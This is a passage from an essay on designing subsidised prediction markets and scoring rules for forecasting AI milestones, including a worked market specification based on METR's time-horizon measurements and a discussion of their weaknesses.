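In a thin market, doubters may find nobody to trade with at a reasonable price. In early November 2026, in Polymarket's market on Anthropic's first stock-market valuation, a Yes share on the range from $1.75 to $2.00 trillion cost 21 cents and a No share cost 85 cents. Anyone who put the chance between 15% and 21% had no reason to trade, although people had traded $127,216 on that range.

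Exchanges often rely on professional firms, called market makers, to quote prices at which they will buy and sell. Kalshi has posted documentation for markets on request, according to *Kalshi Eyes On-Demand Prediction Markets For Concerts, Weather, And Maybe Flights* (Gouker, 2026). A user could ask for a market on the weather at a certain place and time, and market makers would quote a price. A firm can base that price on how often it rains there. On an AI milestone, it would worry about selling to someone from the laboratory who knows more than it does, so it would leave a wide gap between its buying and selling prices or not quote at all.

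The economist Robin Hanson proposed an alternative in which a sponsor pays for a computer that always quotes a price and accepts a limited loss. His logarithmic rule sets the price from the number of shares it has sold:

price of Yes = e^(Y ÷ b) ÷ (e^(Y ÷ b) + e^(N ÷ b))

Y and N are the numbers of Yes and No shares sold so far, and the sponsor chooses b. With a larger b, a trade of a given size moves the price less. Moving the price up from p to q costs b × ln((1 − p) ÷ (1 − q)).

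Suppose b is 1,000, the price is 50%, and a trader who believes the chance is 60% buys until the price reaches 60%. The trader gets 405 shares for $223, or about 55 cents each. If the event happens, the shares pay $405, for a profit of $182. If it doesn't, the trader loses the $223. If the true chance is 60%, the trader makes about $20 on average, which the sponsor pays, in effect, as a fee for correcting the price. On a market that starts at 50%, the sponsor cannot lose more than b × ln 2, or $693, however many people trade.

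If b is small, a few dollars from enthusiastic traders will move the price, but if b is large and few people trade, the price stays near where the sponsor set it. Baghestanian and Walker's experiment showed how much a meaningless starting number can influence traders. None of the laboratory bubble markets described so far used this rule, so the case for it rests on its arithmetic rather than on direct evidence that it shrinks bubbles.

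### Interest, limits and fees

Paying interest on positions removed most of the error that waiting caused in Maresca's simulations, and it brought traders back to the market. It did less to narrow the gap between the best offers to buy and sell, which fell from 2.7 cents to 2.3 cents in the two-year markets. The gap in the four-day markets was just over a cent, so interest does not replace a market maker.

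Maresca suggests that future work could test paying interest on the money a trader originally put in, which would reassure people who worry about a falling price. This would be harder to fund than interest on the shares' current value. A dollar backs each pair of Yes and No shares, and the exchange can keep it in government debt. Because the two prices add up to a dollar, the interest that dollar earns exactly covers interest on their current value. But if both sides paid 50 cents and the owner of Yes then sells at 80 cents, the two current holders have put in $1.30 between them, while only one dollar is earning interest.

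Stake limits are often meant to keep rich traders from dominating a price, but a dollar limit favors Yes buyers when the price is low. In 2016, the exchange PredictIt limited each person to $850 per market. On a contract priced at 5 cents, $850 buys 17,000 Yes shares but only about 890 No shares, so it would take 19 No buyers at the limit to match one Yes buyer. A limit on the number of shares treats both sides equally.

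Any limit also weakens the traders who know best. In one experiment that Porter and Smith review, three graduate students who had studied bubbles traded against inexperienced people and could sell short. By period 11 they had sold all they were allowed to and could not offset the others' buying. They then had to buy shares back, which kept the price above the shares' value to the end.

A ban on borrowing is the easiest choice, because margin buying enlarged laboratory bubbles among inexperienced traders. A daily limit on price changes did harm in experiments. Porter and Smith describe six markets in which the price could move each period by at most twice the average dividend. Among new traders, the swing from the most underpriced to the most overpriced period averaged 251% of the share's starting value, compared with 121% in ordinary markets. The experimenters suspected that traders felt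 safer and so stayed in longer. Once the price began to fall, it dropped by the maximum every period and nobody bought on the way down. On an AI contract, such a limit would also delay a justified response to news such as the Riemann proof.

A fee of 10 cents on each side of a trade lowered that swing to 73%, but only two markets of new traders tested it, and their bubbles lasted as long as usual. A fee on a dated contract also reduces the few cents that a doubter can earn by betting against a long shot, a drawback the laboratory design leaves out.

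### Insiders

Rules for insiders should distinguish people who can influence the result from people who only know it early. Someone at METR who checks whether a model cheated on a task could change the measured time horizon, and a bet would give that person a reason to do so. That risk outweighs any accuracy their knowledge would add to the price, so they should not trade at all.

The case for barring employees of AI companies is less clear. Their trades can make a price more accurate shortly before an announcement but keep outsiders away for the rest of the year. A sponsor who wants to know in 2027 what will happen in 2029 should therefore bar employees too. That requires checking identities, and it won't stop an employee from tipping off a friend.

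### Forecasts that nobody can resell

A scoring rule grades each forecast against the outcome, so nobody gains by reselling to a more excited buyer. The Brier score, for example, is the squared gap between the stated chance and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. Someone who believes the chance is 20% and says so expects a score of 0.2 × 0.64 + 0.8 × 0.04, or 0.16. Saying 50% would give an expected score of 0.25, and saying 5% would give about 0.18. A scoring rule is called proper if the honest answer gets the best expected score.

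Metaculus scores forecasts with a logarithmic rule, which uses the same mathematics as Hanson's market maker. A trader who moves the market price from 50% to 60% wins 1,000 × ln(0.6 ÷ 0.5), or $182, if the event happens. Hanson's market maker is in effect a scoring rule that forecasters take turns using, and each gains or loses money on the change they made.

Prizes can give forecasters who want to win a reason to exaggerate, even under a proper scoring rule. If a tournament has few questions and pays only the top few places, the winners will mostly be people who said 1% or 99% and were lucky. Paying forecasters in proportion to their scores avoids this problem.

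Scores also do little to discourage stale forecasts when the answer is years away. Metaculus averages a forecaster's score over the time that a question is open, so an outdated forecast loses points, but the forecaster doesn't see the loss until the question closes. The site could drop any forecast that its owner has not renewed within, say, three months. The published date would then reflect people who are still paying attention, but the crowd would be smaller and might consist largely of enthusiasts.

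When nobody can check the answer to a question soon, some researchers have proposed paying forecasters by comparing their answers with one another. Siddarth Srinivasan, Ezra Karger and Yiling Chen proposed a design in 2023 in which forecasters answer in turn, seeing the earlier answers. After each answer there is a small chance that the question closes. Most forecasters are then paid by how well they predicted the last answer, which stands in for the truth because the last forecaster has seen the most. The researchers proved that forecasters who expect the others to be honest can gain very little by being dishonest themselves.

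But repeating the published figure can also be a stable result, even when forecasters privately disagree with it. Suppose the published figure for AGI by 2035 is 40%, and a forecaster has good private reasons to say 70%. If that forecaster expects the last person to stay near 40%, they earn more by reporting 40%. When everyone reasons this way, the figure stays at 40% whatever people privately think. Bao and colleagues' forecasting markets had the same fault, since in the worked example the one participant who knew the true value earned nothing.

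Some evidence suggests that the danger of forecasters coordinating on an answer is manageable. In 2021, Karger and other researchers paid people to predict a separate group's forecasts on questions with checkable answers. The predictions were about as accurate as those of people paid for accuracy. AGI is a harder case because everyone can coordinate on a famous published number.

A designer can reduce speculation by scoring today's forecasts against those that a new group makes in 2029, when it will have seen two more years of AI progress. Forecasters would still gain by predicting the mood of 2029, so those who expect hype then have an incentive to forecast high now.

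### A worked specification

Suppose a foundation has $50,000 and wants a forecast of when an AI model will succeed 80% of the time on software tasks that take a skilled person eight hours. The median dates from different groups in the LEAP panel ranged from 2028 to 2037.

| Part | Rule |
|---|---|
| Event | METR publishes an 80% time horizon of at least eight hours for a publicly released model |
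| Periods | First half of 2027, second half of 2027, 2028, 2029, and "2030 or later", which includes never |
| Date that counts | The release of the earliest model that qualifies; METR has until 90 days after a period ends to publish |
| Settlement | METR's central estimate by its current method, with payment 30 days later so that it can correct mistakes |
| If METR stops measuring | Three researchers, named in advance, apply METR's published code to the best data available |
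| Trading | One auction a day, with Hanson's market maker taking part |
| Subsidy | At most $50,000, with b at about 21,700 |
| Interest | The rate on short-term government debt, paid on current value |
| Limits | 9,000 shares per person in any period, no borrowing, no limit on price changes |
| Who may not trade | METR's staff and contractors, and employees of AI developers |

The sponsor should take the starting prices from a survey of forecasters who have not seen one another's answers, and give no period less than 10%. Hanson's rule works the same way for five outcomes as for two, and the sponsor's largest possible loss is b × ln(1 ÷ lowest starting price). With a lowest price of 10%, that is 2.3 times b, which gives the value of b in the table.

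If "before 2028" stands at 40%, a trader who pushes it to 50% pays about $3,960 for about 8,800 shares, just under the limit. If 50% is the correct probability, the trader gains about $440 on average, which is fair pay for an afternoon's reading but too little for a month of research. Doubling that gain would require doubling the subsidy.

The same forecasters could also answer the question on a site that scores forecasts but has no trading. If the market price rose well above their median forecast, that would be a reason to suspect speculation, although the traders might just be quicker to update.

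The threshold may need to change before the market opens. At the growth rate METR reported earlier, AI would have passed eight hours around October 2026, so the sponsor should first check the measurements in the November update by Kinniment and colleagues. If a model has already passed eight hours, the sponsor could raise the threshold, for example to 40 hours, and keep the rest of the design.

### What could still go wrong

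The largest weakness is the measurement. The 80% time horizon depends on the steepness, β, of the curve that METR fits to a model's results. METR (2026) gives the formula, which in this case is:

80% horizon = 50% horizon × (1/4)^(1 ÷ β)

If β is 1, a model with an 80% horizon of eight hours has a 50% horizon of 32 hours. With a flatter curve, where β is two-thirds, it is 64 hours. Both are far above 16 hours, the point past which METR called its measurements unreliable with the tasks it had in the summer of 2026. A threshold of 40 hours would put the 50% horizon even further above that limit.

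Long tasks are also hard to time. When METR (2026) enlarged its collection in January, it had 31 tasks of eight hours or more but had measured how long people took on only five of them. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that a plausible systematic error in the human times would move every horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. At one doubling every four months, that is about five months earlier or later, enough to move the event into another period. Counting people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, equivalent to about two months of progress at most. The speed of the trend barely changed in any version, so the measure is better evidence of how fast AI is improving than of when it crosses a threshold.

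The method for calculating time horizons can change too. Until March 2026, a mistake in METR's calculation affected its published figures. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recalculated the horizons of 26 models without METR's assumption that tasks get steadily harder for AI as the logarithm of human time rises. It found that tasks that take humans 2 to 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI, and that METR's assumption was close to right for longer tasks. That is reassuring for an eight-hour threshold, but a contract that let someone choose the method afterward would invite a dispute.

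METR also doesn't measure every model. In an August copy of its page, Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 had no published horizon. A model could pass eight hours without anyone measuring it, so the contract would be partly a bet on whether METR has the staff to test it. The 90-day allowance helps only if METR chooses to test that model.

Even an accurate result may overstate the length of the jobs a model can take over from an experienced employee. METR's times come from people who are new to a task, and an expert who knew the project would probably need less time.

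Nobody has tested these design choices in combination. The evidence for each comes from separate experiments, mostly with students and a different asset, and some choices may work against each other. For example, a daily auction may deter the active traders the subsidy is meant to attract.

### Whether the money is better spent elsewhere

In the essay mentioned earlier, a former top-ranked trader on Manifold argues that philanthropists should stop paying for forecasting. The essayist estimates that donors in effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct money to where it does the most good, have spent close to $100 million on forecasting platforms, research and tools. The movement can point to hens freed from cages and about 200,000 lives saved by malaria charities, but the essayist sees no comparable list of decisions improved by forecasting. If forecasts were so useful, the essayist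 argues, funders would be hiring teams of forecasters or subsidizing markets on important questions, but they have mostly paid for platforms.

Exchanges now make plenty of money without donors, but they don't spend it on such questions. Traders put about $142 billion through Kalshi in the third quarter of 2026, according to *What We Learned About Robinhood And Prediction Markets In Q3 Earnings* (Gouker, 2026). About $68 billion of that involved parlays, which are single bets that pay only if every one of several events happens.

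One commenter had used market prices on nuclear war to decide when to evacuate a conference venue and how many emergency supplies to keep there. The essayist found this interesting but was not persuaded. Another commenter agreed that the record so far is not great, but expected forecasts to become more useful as AGI approaches, because important questions would be easier to state precisely and there would be better trends to extrapolate.

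In any market on catastrophe, including the evacuation example, a trader who correctly bets on disaster may have no use for the winnings. Suppose the true chance of a nuclear attack is 10%, and money becomes worthless in a quarter of those cases. Traders who care only about the cases where they can spend their winnings would price the contract at 0.075 ÷ 0.975, or about 7.7%. The evacuation threshold should therefore be lower than it would be if the price equaled the true probability. The same correction would apply to contracts on an AI disaster.

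Sarma and colleagues explain the missing results differently. They argue that officials have underused forecasts partly because no one can tell from a 20% chance of some event which action would change that chance. They suggest asking "what is the chance if we do this, and if we don't?" and writing plans that name in advance the development that would trigger a review.

The essay's argument is strongest against building more general platforms, since several already exist and there is little evidence that they change decisions. It is weaker against paying for a particular forecast that someone has agreed to act on. The $100 million would have covered about 2,000 subsidies like the one above, but by the essay's own standard most of them would be a waste unless a sponsor could first name the decision and the price that would change it. A price that triggers a decision also becomes worth manipulating,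 and in the worked example moving it ten points would cost less than $4,000.
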